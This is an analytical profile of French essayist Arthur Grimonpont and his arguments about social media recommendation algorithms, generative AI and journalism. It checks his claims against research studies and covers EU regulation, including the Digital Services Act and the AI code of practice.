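# Arthur Grimonpont's interviews and media appearances on algorithms and AI

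## Who Arthur Grimonpont is and where he has spoken

Arthur Grimonpont is a French engineer, consultant and essayist who writes about the power of algorithms over what people read, watch and believe. He wrote *Algocratie*, an essay on social media published by Actes Sud in 2022. He then began working on artificial intelligence for Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a Paris-based organisation that defends press freedom.

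Since the book, he has argued in public that platforms that compete for people's time, such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, promote falsehood and anger over careful work. More recently he has turned to chatbots and similar systems, and to their effects on journalism and on the people who confide in them. He advocates new laws and seldom presents his own research, so his claims have to be checked against other people's measurements.

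### The basic terms

A recommendation algorithm is a program that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. Two people who open TikTok at the same moment get different videos because the program ranks the available videos differently for each. Platforms also run moderation algorithms, which, according to Enssib's *Les algorithmes des plateformes*, detect posts that plainly break the law or the platform's terms so that the company can delete them, cut off their income or make them less visible. Most of Grimonpont's complaints concern recommendation, which determines how many people see a post.

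Engagement means the user reactions that a platform can measure, such as viewing time, clicks, replies and shares. Platforms try to predict and increase these reactions. Much of the dispute about social media arises because a reply counts as engagement whether its writer is grateful or furious.

The attention economy is the market in which services compete for people's time and sell it to advertisers. The political scientist François Debras explains its logic in *Transparence des réseaux sociaux et intérêts économiques*. Social networks make their money from advertising, so they want users to stay as long as possible, and their algorithms analyze users' behavior to select the content most likely to provoke a reaction.

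Generative AI systems, including chatbots that answer questions about the news, produce text, images, sound or video, whereas recommendation algorithms arrange material that somebody else has made. Reporters Without Borders (2025) made the same distinction for newsrooms, saying that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, affect the production of content as well as its distribution. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a chatbot that summarises the day's events also selects which events and sources to include.

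### From food supply to social media

Grimonpont first worked as an engineer and researcher in regional planning. He and Félix Lallemand coordinated a report on food resilience for Les Greniers d'Abondance, a French association that studies how well local food systems would withstand climate change, energy shortages and other shocks.

He has traced his interest in algorithms to that period. In a 2025 interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, *We're trapped on social media just because everyone else is using it*, he said that he had founded an NGO on climate change and food production and had spent a good part of his career on the subject, though he does not consider himself a climate activist. He and his colleagues put time and money into a long study in which they justified and sourced every figure. He said the platforms' algorithms ignored it because it did not immediately capture the public's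 attention.

The story is weak evidence because a technical study of food security would also struggle to find readers in a bookshop or on a newspaper's front page, and Grimonpont gave no figures for how many people his study reached through any channel. He anticipated part of this objection, telling Ara that one could conclude that such work does not belong on social networks, but could equally conclude that the networks are not set up to prioritise what is important. The second conclusion depends on a judgement about what a network ought to do, which readership figures cannot settle.

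The episode explains why a food systems planner wrote a book about social media. He had come to think that societies could not deal with climate change unless their members had access to the same basic information. It may also explain why he often compares social networks to fast food.

### *Algocratie*, the book and the word

Actes Sud published the first edition in its series Domaine du possible. A Canadian bookseller lists it as Grimonpont's *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes*, released on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, "the algorithm" meant the program behind a social media feed, and Grimonpont had to work out his position on chatbots afterwards.

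A Catalan edition, *Algoritmocràcia*, was on sale by June 2025. Ara's English version of the interview gives the publisher as "Libros del Siglo", most likely a mistranslation of the Catalan house Llibres del Segle. On 27 August 2025, Actes Sud published a 352-page French paperback of *Algocratie*, subtitled *Vivre libre à l'heure des algorithmes* ("living free in the age of algorithms"). Booksellers list the paperback under Grimonpont, Lou Herrmann and Jean-Marc Jancovici, a French engineer well known for his work on energy and climate, but don't state what Herrmann and Jancovici contributed.

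According to the publisher's description of the paperback, the thesis starts from the claim that five billion people have unknowingly let a handful of technology companies organise their social, political and cultural life. Social networks have become the first point of access to information, so the algorithms that build people's feeds determine which ideas spread. In the contest for attention, ignorance, lies and excess prevail "by default" over knowledge, honesty and nuance. The proposed remedy is a "democracy of information", in which people would control the algorithms that now control them.

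The key words are "by default", which mean that bad information would win because of how platforms rank posts, even if nobody set out to deceive anyone. Researchers can test that by comparing a feed ranked for engagement with one ranked in some other way. It is much harder to test whether people gave up power "without knowing it", and plenty of users know that a company selects what they see. The description also equates five billion people with half of humanity, when the true share is about three-fifths.

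Before Grimonpont used "algocracy" in his title, the sociologist A. Aneesh had used it in *Virtual Migration* (2006), a study of programmers in India who worked for American companies without leaving home. Aneesh wanted to know how people so far apart were coordinated, and found that software did much of the coordinating. A bureaucracy depends on staff to learn and obey rules they could break, but code can work without that obedience because it fixes in advance which actions are possible. For example, order-entry software can prevent a clerk from submitting an order without a customer number.

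John Danaher, a philosopher of law in Ireland, brought the word "algocracy" into political theory with *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that public decisions, such as those of courts and government agencies, may lose their legitimacy if officials rely on algorithms that citizens cannot follow or take part in, even when the decisions are good. He doubted that either resisting such systems or adapting to them would fully solve the problem.

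The platforms in Grimonpont's book don't fit either account well. A feed has power because it shows some things first to billions of people and puts others where few will look. It does not block users' actions as Aneesh's software did, since anyone can close TikTok and open a newspaper. Nor does it issue official decisions of the sort that worried Danaher. "Rule by algorithms" is also slightly misleading, because companies choose what their algorithms pursue and can change it. Grimonpont himself acknowledges this when he argues that a few firms hold the power. The Belgian computer scientist Hugues Bersini published a different book called *Algocratie* in 2023.

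### His work at Reporters Without Borders

Grimonpont was working with RSF by the autumn of 2023. RSF began drafting the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, a set of ethical principles for newsrooms, that July and published it with 16 partner organisations on 10 November, according to the Ethical Journalism Network's *Launched Paris Charter on AI and Journalism*. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, chaired the commission that wrote the charter. Grimonpont was the commission's rapporteur, the member who usually keeps track of discussions and prepares the text. GIJN, a global network of investigative journalists and one of the partners, lists him in that role under RSF's name. He may well have joined when the drafting started, but his starting date is unclear.

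In December 2023, the Reuters Institute's seminar announcement *Exploring RSF's new AI charter for journalism* (2023) listed him as a "project manager" at RSF. By June 2025, Ara was introducing him as the head of RSF's AI and global issues office.

The latest dated confirmation that Grimonpont holds the post is Ara's introduction, so it is uncertain whether he still holds it in December 2026. Vincent Berthier, who also speaks for RSF about technology, already headed its technology and journalism desk in February 2025, four months before the Ara interview. The two men therefore held their posts at the same time, and a 2026 quote from Berthier on AI would not show that he had replaced Grimonpont.

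RSF's reports and recommendations on AI are the organisation's positions, which its staff negotiate and its leaders approve. They are not quotations from Grimonpont, although he may have drafted some of them and may agree with all of them.

### Talks, interviews and op-eds

The following appearances have a confirmed date or month, host and subject.

- 6 December 2023, online seminar. The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism in Oxford, invited him to speak for an hour about the Paris Charter.
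- 25 September 2024, newspaper op-ed. He signed Le Monde's *For Algorithmic Pluralism!* (2024), a collective appeal to open up social networks and let users choose how algorithms sort their feeds.
- 18 October 2024, podcast. He and Bahareh Heravi feature in an episode on AI and ethics in journalism from the Reuters Institute's series "Fellowship Takeaways", which Oxford University's *Arthur Grimonpont* page lists.
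- June 2025, talk in Barcelona. The Catalan Communication Society, part of the learned academy Institut d'Estudis Catalans, invited him to speak about the need to set limits on social media.
- 14 June 2025, press interview. Ara questioned him during the Barcelona visit about social media, regulation and people's attachment to chatbots.

The list is incomplete. It includes no broadcasts on France Culture or any other French radio station, though a writer with a book from a large French publisher may well have appeared on some.

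Only the Ara interview quotes him at any length. The seminar announcement and the podcast listing show that he appeared and what the subject was, but not what he argued. The podcast was released on 18 October 2024, but he may have made the remarks months earlier, because the series consists of short extracts from the institute's seminars.

Grimonpont was one of more than eighty people and organisations that signed the appeal in Le Monde, among them the heads of Radio France, Arte France and Arcep, the French telecoms regulator. A signature shows broad agreement with the text, but not who wrote which line or how strongly each signatory felt about each demand. Grimonpont signed as "engineer, author of Algocratie" and did not mention his employer, RSF, though he had been working with it for about a year. RSF itself did not sign. The appeal is therefore better evidence of his personal views than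 of RSF's policy. It also shows that in September 2024 he backed a single programme for social networks and generative AI, with openness rules for both.

The English translation of Ara's interview is weak. In it, Grimonpont refers to the "liar's profit", which English-speaking researchers call the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain once the public doubts all evidence. The translation also gives the length of his food study as 3,000 pages, which is improbable for a report he hoped would circulate on social media. His general meaning is clear enough, but an odd figure or phrase may be the translator's.

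## How platforms compete for attention, and what he would change

Grimonpont explained his reasoning about the platforms most fully on 4 July 2023, before any of the appearances listed above. The French National Assembly's committee on culture and education questioned him alongside Christophe Deloire, then head of RSF, and Nathalie Sonnac, a communication professor who chaired an advisory council on media education. The transcript is the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde sur l'information et l'éducation à l'ère du numérique* (2023). His answers to Ara two years later are shorter but add new remedies.

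He told the deputies that social networks differ in appearance but all depend on the attention economy. Each platform's algorithm therefore picks the content most likely to hold a given user's attention at a given moment. Sensational, hateful and false posts hold attention better, so they reach more people. Citizens end up without the shared facts they need to argue productively.

Grimonpont blames the goal that a company sets for its algorithm, and said that no Machiavellian engineers were trying to keep hatred alive. Deloire and five co-signatories were harsher in a Taipei Times op-ed (2024), which Grimonpont did not sign. They wrote that one can either earn attention or extort it, and that social media chose to extort it.

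He used a road accident to illustrate why attention is a poor guide to what people want. Drivers who pass a crash can't help looking at it. An algorithm that treated their looking as a sign that they love crashes would show them more along the road.

Grimonpont made the same point when Ara asked whether there was a healthy way to use social media, replying that this was like asking how to eat well in a fast-food restaurant. The interviewer suggested following only friends. Grimonpont answered that algorithms choose almost everything people watch on TikTok and chose 70% of YouTube videos "a couple of years ago". He compared this to a restaurant that has no menu and serves only sugar and hamburgers. The YouTube figure is older than he implied, since a company executive gave it in January 2018. The comparison is also imperfect, because a restaurant serves every customer much the same hamburger,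 while TikTok may show one user chemistry lessons and another conspiracy theories.

### A worked example of ranking

An invented example shows how anger can win without anyone favouring it. Suppose that a platform scores each post by the reactions it predicts and treats a reply as worth ten likes:

Score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply)

Here P(like) is the probability that a user who sees the post will like it, and P(reply) is the probability that they will reply. A calm report with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. An angry post with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so it ranks above the report even though users are less likely to like it.

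If the platform multiplies each score by a reliability factor of 1 for the report and 0.2 for the angry post, the scores become 0.15 and 0.108, and the report moves ahead. Any factor below about 0.28 for the angry post would also put the report first. Adjusting the weights is less effective. If a reply counted no more than a like, the angry post would still lead by 0.09 to 0.06, and the report would lead only if a reply were worth less than a quarter of a like.

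Real weights can differ more than the ones in this example. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The code also lowered the scores of posts that users seemed likely to report or ask to see less often, a penalty the example leaves out.

### Which posts gain reach

Grimonpont supported this step with two figures that need correcting. He told the deputies that adding an insult to a tweet makes people 20% more likely to share it. He gave no source, but the number matches a finding by William Brady and colleagues in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017). They examined more than half a million tweets on contested political subjects and found that each additional moral-emotional word, a category far broader than insults, was associated with about 20% more retweets.

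He also cited an MIT study, which he dated to 2019, in which disinformation spread six times faster than the truth on Twitter. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published it in 2018 as *The spread of true and false news online*. They traced about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had assessed, and the true ones took about six times as long as the false ones to reach 1,500 people. However, their data run from 2006 to 2017, and Twitter showed posts in chronological order until early 2016, so much of the falsehood spread because people shared it, without a ranking algorithm.

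Smitha Milli and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In early 2023 they asked about 800 Twitter users to rate two sets of posts: those the platform's algorithm ranked highest for them, and the latest ones from accounts they followed. Ranking for engagement favoured anger by a moderate margin. Among the political posts, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological set, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but not its political picks.

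The evidence on false stories is weaker. In an interview for Droits & Libertés, *Réseaux sociaux* (2026), the French mathematician David Chavalarias agrees that toxic posts travel further and that the people who post them gain followers faster, but he adds that most false stories reach almost nobody. Most of what platforms promote or demote is opinion, slanted statements and speculation, which no fact-checker could rule true or false. If Chavalarias is right, a platform could remove every provable falsehood and still have most of the problem.

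### Whether feeds change political views

The best experiments available in 2023 suggested that changing the feed had little effect on people's politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), moving a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. They reported that these users spent much less time on the platforms but became no less polarised. The users also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what Grimonpont's account predicts. Critics later pointed out that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of the study, so its ordinary algorithm may perform worse.

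Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, describes a ten-day trial with 1,256 users during the 2024 US campaign. The researchers didn't need the company's permission because they used a browser extension that reordered posts as people scrolled. People who saw less partisan hostility and anti-democratic content felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared the change to roughly three years of the usual American trend.

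In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm on nearly 5,000 American users for seven weeks. They published the results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalty and dislike of the other side did not change significantly. Chavalarias was almost certainly referring to this experiment when he told Droits & Libertés that seven weeks of X's recommendations raised hostility to Volodymyr Zelensky by 7.4% on average, an effect he called considerable.

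Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them in the chronological feed. That may help explain Meta's null result, since the users in that study had also had an algorithmic feed for years before the researchers removed it.

Grimonpont told Ara that populism is mostly far-right because algorithms amplify divisive content and far-right leaders produce more of it. The X results fit the direction of his claim. But they come from one platform in one country, a few months after Elon Musk bought X, so they can't explain the rise of populist parties everywhere.

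One of his own examples also weakens his claim that no one has to intend the outcome. He told Ara that Facebook had cut its amplification of news to a quarter between 2018 and 2024, and he called this possibly the largest act of censorship in history. The English version has "quadrupled", but the context clearly requires a decrease. Meta had announced during those years that it would show people less news and politics. Managers made that decision, and a law aimed only at engagement ranking would not have prevented it.

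### Why people stay

Grimonpont says people who dislike what platforms give them stay because others do. He told Ara about a University of Chicago study in which students wanted about 50 euros a month to give up TikTok, but would pay 30 dollars if their friends left too.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), with more than a thousand American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked how much it would be worth to each student to have the others at their university deactivate too. On average, users would pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. The researchers said they would carry out some of the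 choices, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

Grimonpont remembered the result fairly well. An ordinary measure of value would count the $59 as a benefit of TikTok, but much of it reflects the disadvantage of being the only one missing. This also answers the common defence that people would not spend hours on platforms they disliked.

But he went too far when he told Ara that people stay "just because" everyone else does. In the study, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the product existed. The rest were not, and a law that emptied the platforms would take away something they value. Four weeks is also a short time, and the participants were students on campuses, where social life depends heavily on these apps. A retired person who follows a gardening channel may not be trapped at all.

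The trap also has little to do with ranking. If all their friends used a network, people would fear missing out by leaving it, even if its feed were purely chronological. Changing the algorithm and helping people leave together are therefore separate tasks, though Grimonpont tends to treat them as one.

### The link to ecological crises

Grimonpont told the deputies that an "invisible crisis" in the information space prevents societies from solving all their other crises. He defined the information space as everything that helps people understand the world. He worried less about falsehood than about distraction, because an "ocean of insignificance" draws attention away from what matters. For example, the UN's climate science panel had less than 3% as many Twitter followers as the French account of the football club Paris Saint-Germain.

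When a deputy asked about the environmental footprint of screens, he called it secondary, as it would be for a tank or a gun. He thought the larger danger was a public that no longer agreed there was a climate problem. With Ara, he compared tackling climate change under present conditions to crossing the Atlantic in a storm with no chart and a drunken captain.

His main evidence was an analysis of the 200 most-viewed YouTube videos on climate change, in which half of the views went to conspiracy theories or climate scepticism. This appears to be Joachim Allgaier's *Science and Environmental Communication on YouTube* (2019). He reports the split in views correctly but misdescribes the sample. Allgaier collected 200 videos using ten search terms, including "chemtrails" and "geoengineering". Most of the videos that contradicted the science were about chemtrails, the belief that aircraft secretly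 spray chemicals, and a search for that term would be expected to return such videos. Allgaier also took steps to avoid personalised results, so the study does not show what YouTube recommends to an ordinary viewer.

Public opinion is also less confused than Grimonpont suggests. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries (*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, 2024) and found that 89% wanted their governments to do more. People underestimated how many others were willing to contribute, and a distorted feed could be one reason. But if governments move slowly despite that much support, they must face other obstacles, such as cost and organised opposition. The football comparison is weaker still, because clubs drew larger crowds than scientists long before Twitter existed.

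### His remedies and the objections

Grimonpont does not think individuals can solve the problem by leaving the platforms, because they still have to live among people who stay. He considers media education essential but not enough, since few people have time to check the news as a journalist would. He wants laws that change what the platforms reward.

He told Ara that the law should begin by forcing platforms to amplify quality content. In the example above, this would mean requiring something like the reliability factor, and someone would have to choose values such as the 0.2. He suggested that citizens could vote on what counts as quality. The interviewer found the idea frightening, and Grimonpont replied that people know perfectly well when they are consuming rubbish.

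Good evidence supports him. For *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about particular outlets, but both trusted mainstream ones more than hyperpartisan or fake ones. A politically balanced average of their ratings came close to the ratings of professional fact-checkers. But people distrusted sites they had never heard of, so a vote would penalise a good new outlet.

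His other answer is to have inspectors examine how a newsroom works, including whether it follows a code of ethics, cross-checks its facts and protects its sources, rather than judge articles one by one. RSF, his employer, already promotes a certification scheme of this kind, the Journalism Trust Initiative, so it has an interest in the proposal. Following formal procedures doesn't guarantee that a newsroom's stories are accurate, and an independent blogger can report accurately without them.

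He told the deputies that it would be dangerous to let an authority censor particular posts or accounts at its discretion. He preferred democratic, decentralised control over how information circulates. Jean-Claude Raux, a Green deputy, quoted him as saying that people should decide collectively on the rules of distribution, not on the content. Sonnac reminded the committee that social networks had given people a new way to express themselves directly and that many freedom movements had started there. Grimonpont compared freedom of opinion on TikTok to freedom of movement inside a giant shopping centre.

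That reply does not fully answer the objection. A rule that cuts a lawful post's score by four-fifths leaves the post online but hides it from most of its audience, and a government that influenced the rule could use it to suppress criticism. Grimonpont said some platforms had tried decentralised control successfully, but he did not name them or explain who would vote.

Bridging algorithms might avoid part of the difficulty. Luke Thorburn explains in *Algoritmes pont* that ranking by engagement gives the most extreme voices too much visibility, and that designers can try to rank for common ground instead. For example, X attaches a user-written correction to a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so no official has to rule on the truth. The method would do little to help an accurate report that one side detests.

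The Le Monde appeal that Grimonpont signed would let people choose how algorithms sort their feeds. *Votre attention, s'il vous plaît !*, by members of France's digital advisory council (CNNum), suggests a right to configure content and a right to interoperability, which would let services work with one another. But users might choose feeds full of quarrels. Grimonpont can't guarantee both that users decide and that good content prevails, and he has not said which should take priority.

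Grimonpont was more willing than his fellow speakers to override users. Sonnac saw no sense in banning networks that everyone uses, but he thought some were wholly harmful and should be banned. He said he had tried several times to watch TikTok for the average user's 95 minutes a day and had never lasted more than 15. He defended firm rules by comparing them to compulsory schooling and gun control, and by pointing to the imbalance between a teenager and a company worth trillions of dollars. These arguments are strongest for children, but he hesitated even there. He supported a minimum age of 15 but acknowledged that teenagers would lose much of their social life without Instagram, and in the long run he preferred to adapt the tools to children. The philosopher Anne Alombert (2024), in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, likewise doubted that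 it was reasonable to control what citizens do before trying to limit the platforms' power.

Grimonpont also proposed that the law should eventually require platforms to fund themselves through subscriptions. He hoped this would end the race for attention as the sole measure of success, though he admitted that Netflix showed it would not solve everything. Netflix is a bigger problem for his proposal than he allowed. Earlier in the hearing he had quoted Reed Hastings, then the head of Netflix, as saying that sleep was its main competitor and that Netflix was winning. Hastings said this in 2017, when Netflix carried no advertising. A subscription company still has reason to keep people watching, to prevent cancellations. Subscriptions would also exclude people who can't afford them.

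By 2025 he was calling for strict identity checks as well. He told Ara that Facebook deletes six billion fake accounts a year, which suggested to him that it had more fake accounts than real ones. That doesn't follow, because Facebook blocks most of these accounts within minutes of their creation, and Meta has estimated that fake accounts make up a few percent of active users. Grimonpont expected protests but thought most people would rather have the checks than not. South Korea introduced a similar rule for large websites in 2007, but its Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012 because it restricted anonymous speech without a clear public benefit. People who criticise a violent employer or an authoritarian state have good reasons to hide their names.

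He has also advocated a public social network. Ara's interviewer doubted it would work, since Bluesky is less toxic than X but has not matched it. Grimonpont agreed that better technology was not enough. He said hundreds of alternatives exist but lose because they were not designed to win the competition for attention, so he would change the rules of that competition first.

### What EU law requires

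The EU regulates recommendation algorithms mainly through the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, a few weeks after the hearing. All but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms which main criteria their algorithms use and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

- They must offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling the user.
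- They must assess every year whether their systems endanger elections, public debate, fundamental rights or minors, and reduce the risks they find, if necessary by changing the algorithm.
- They must pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also demand information, and in October 2024 it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok to explain how their recommendation algorithms work. RSF welcomed the request, wanted the answers made public and urged the Commission to require the platforms to promote reliable sources.

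The Act contains no such obligation and does not forbid ranking for engagement. Grimonpont told the deputies that it went in the right direction but not far enough, because it left the advertising model unchanged. Deloire objected that platforms assess their own risks, which he likened to asking Monsanto to evaluate its own weedkiller.

Enforcement has since moved closer to Grimonpont's concerns. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching them back to the profiled one. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Act because they were addictive by design. Companies may still make the engagement feed the default, so users who want a different feed have to know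 the option exists and find it.

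## What changed in his argument with generative AI

*Algocratie* and the Digital Services Act deal mainly with companies that arrange what other people publish. With generative AI, the company's own program also writes what the user reads. Grimonpont has said much less publicly about this than about feeds, and most of the detailed argument comes from RSF.

### From ranking posts to writing answers

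A feed ranks posts without rewriting them. In the ranking example above, the angry post appeared above the calm report, but a patient user could still scroll down to the report and see who wrote it. A chatbot that answers a question about the news typically searches for relevant pages, picks passages from a few of them and writes a new text. That text may leave out the report, and the user can't scroll down to find it. It may also misstate the report or credit it to someone else.

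Reporters Without Borders (RSF) described this change early, in *Challenges raised by AI regarding the right to information* (2023). It explained that language models generate text that is likely to follow from their input, whether or not it is true, so their false statements look as plausible as their correct ones. Developers have since connected chatbots to web search, which prevents some errors but allows others, such as citing a page that does not support the answer.

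The paper also covered the threat to newsrooms' income. As the cost of producing an article approaches zero, a newsroom that publishes a few careful pieces has to compete with sites that publish thousands designed to be ranked highly by algorithms. Chatbots may also use newsrooms' work to answer readers who would otherwise visit the newsrooms' own sites. Language models do not interview anyone or attend meetings, so if newsrooms lose that income, fewer people will gather the facts that chatbots need. Even a perfectly accurate chatbot could do this damage.

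There is some evidence that readers stop at the answer. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They almost never clicked on a link inside the summary. Google shows summaries more often for long questions, so the summary may not explain the whole gap.

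French institutions now share the concern. Arcep (2026), the telecoms regulator, asked what would happen to the open internet if generative AI became the main way to access it. *Trois conditions pour garantir la fiabilité de l'information et préserver la démocratie*, an op-ed in ActuaLitté, criticizes AI services for taking the place of news outlets without following the outlets' ethical rules.

RSF did not say who wrote the 2023 paper it prepared for the commission that wrote the Paris Charter. Grimonpont was the commission's rapporteur and may have written part of it. The paper contains figures on social media use that he later gave Ara, but those figures circulate widely, so they don't show whether he was involved in writing it.

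### What Grimonpont has said himself

Grimonpont made his clearest statement on chatbots and the news in a short answer to Ara in June 2025. Asked what news outlets had done wrong in their dealings with social networks, he was reluctant to blame them, because they were short of money and needed the audience. He then said the same thing was happening with AI chat services, as major outlets made deals with internet giants "without any guarantee of integrity or pluralism".

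Grimonpont applies his argument about platforms to generative AI. He argues that in both cases a few private companies stand between newsrooms and readers, and newsrooms accept their terms because they need the money or the audience.

He overstated the point about guarantees. When Le Monde announced its agreement with OpenAI in March 2024, it said that ChatGPT would credit its articles and link to them. But the agreement doesn't guarantee pluralism, because a contract between one newspaper and one AI company does nothing for outlets that have no contract.

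Grimonpont also began to discuss people who fall in love with chatbots. He told Ara about a teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. The boy's mother sued the company, which agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused his death. Grimonpont said the service had about 20 million users who spent an hour and a half a day on it, and he expected lifelike video characters soon.

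He also said that 200,000 people had signed a petition after an investor bought Character.AI and banned sexual conversations. This account is muddled. Users were already petitioning against Character.AI's filter by early 2023, and in 2024 Google hired the founders and licensed the technology but did not buy the company.

AI companions partly fit his earlier argument, because their makers also gain when people stay longer. But the collective trap does not apply, because a person can leave an AI companion without losing touch with anyone else. People stay because they are attached to the companion, and a law that moved everyone off the service together would not make losing it easier.

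### What Reporters Without Borders has asked for

Six people signed the January 2024 op-ed in the Taipei Times: Christophe Deloire, Maria Ressa, the journalism scholars Charlie Beckett and Anya Schiffrin, and the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Stuart Russell. Grimonpont was not one of them, though a reader could easily credit it to him because it uses the phrase "we at Reporters without Borders". The signatories expected chatbots to become a primary way of getting news. They wanted outlets that negotiate with AI companies to demand fair payment and solid guarantees of quality, pluralism and reliability. Seventeen months later, Grimonpont complained to Ara that outlets were signing deals without such guarantees.

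In June 2024 RSF published seven recommendations, addressed mainly to the EU, as *AI and the Right to Information*. Grimonpont's part in them is unclear. RSF asked governments to:

1. Classify AI systems that play a structural role in spreading news, including chatbots that answer questions about it, as high-risk, and make them favour diverse and reliable sources.
2. Punish people who deliberately publish harmful deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, and make AI companies prevent them.
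3. Give newsrooms the right to know when AI companies use their work, to refuse and to receive fair payment.
4. Fund AI safety and independent testing, and make developers liable for harm.
5. Pay for AI tools in the public interest, including a language model based on European news.
6. End the AI arms race and agree on international rules.
7. Give regulators resources in proportion to the industry's power, and hold the pace of AI development to what people can control.

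The first recommendation extends Grimonpont's proposed remedy for feeds to chatbots. It would have a stronger effect on chatbots, because a chatbot may draw on only three or four sources, and whoever defines "reliable" would largely decide which ones. The last recommendation, that 10% of AI companies' annual budgets should pay for international oversight, is ambitious but vague. Reporters Without Borders did not say how to separate the AI budget of a company like Google from the rest of its spending.

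### Loss of control and other catastrophic risks

The harms Grimonpont described to Ara, such as a less informed public and lonely people attached to chatbots, could all come from AI systems that remain under their owners' control. He did not raise the fear, held by some AI researchers, that people could lose control of very capable systems, with disastrous results.

RSF has gone further, linking an AI arms race to "existential threats to human societies" in its recommendations and citing the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. In 2025 its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose organisers included Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). It warned that meaningful human control would become increasingly difficult and asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end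 of 2026. Grimonpont's own views cannot be inferred from Bruttin's signature.

### Why RSF left the talks on the EU's code

RSF had a chance to put some of its demands into practice when the EU drafted a code for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that the code sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

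RSF took part in drafting the European AI Code of Practice but withdrew on 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft appeared. In Eunews' *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025), Bruttin complained that the draft had no concrete provision to address the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information. RSF also objected to the industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Berthier (2025), of RSF's technology desk, wrote that the organisation would not be the "useful idiots" of self-regulation. Bruttin and Berthier defended the decision in public. It is unclear whether Grimonpont took part in the talks.

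Others had similar objections. Eunews reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission on 25 March. They said the draft made it voluntary for companies to assess risks to democracy and fundamental rights, and that they had never intended this. The European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025) describes a joint letter, sent on 21 March, in which journalists, translators and writers called the draft "industry-friendly".

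The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, partly addressed the critics' objections. Companies with the most capable models must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when they look for serious dangers. They must also assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of powerful decision-makers. Manipulation is the closest of these to RSF's concerns, but the code has no rule on how a chatbot should choose or credit news sources.

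Signing the code is voluntary. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports that Meta refused. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that OpenAI said it would sign. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. These complaints do not disprove RSF's charge, because companies can weaken a text and still dislike what remains. RSF had called the process "doomed to fail", but it produced a code that most of the leading American developers signed.

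On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, have models evaluated, order corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as CeSIA explained in *Attachez vos ceintures*. Models already on sale when the rules took effect in August 2025 have a two-year grace period, according to WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A wrong answer about the news would not by itself lead to a fine.

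### How often chatbots fail on the news

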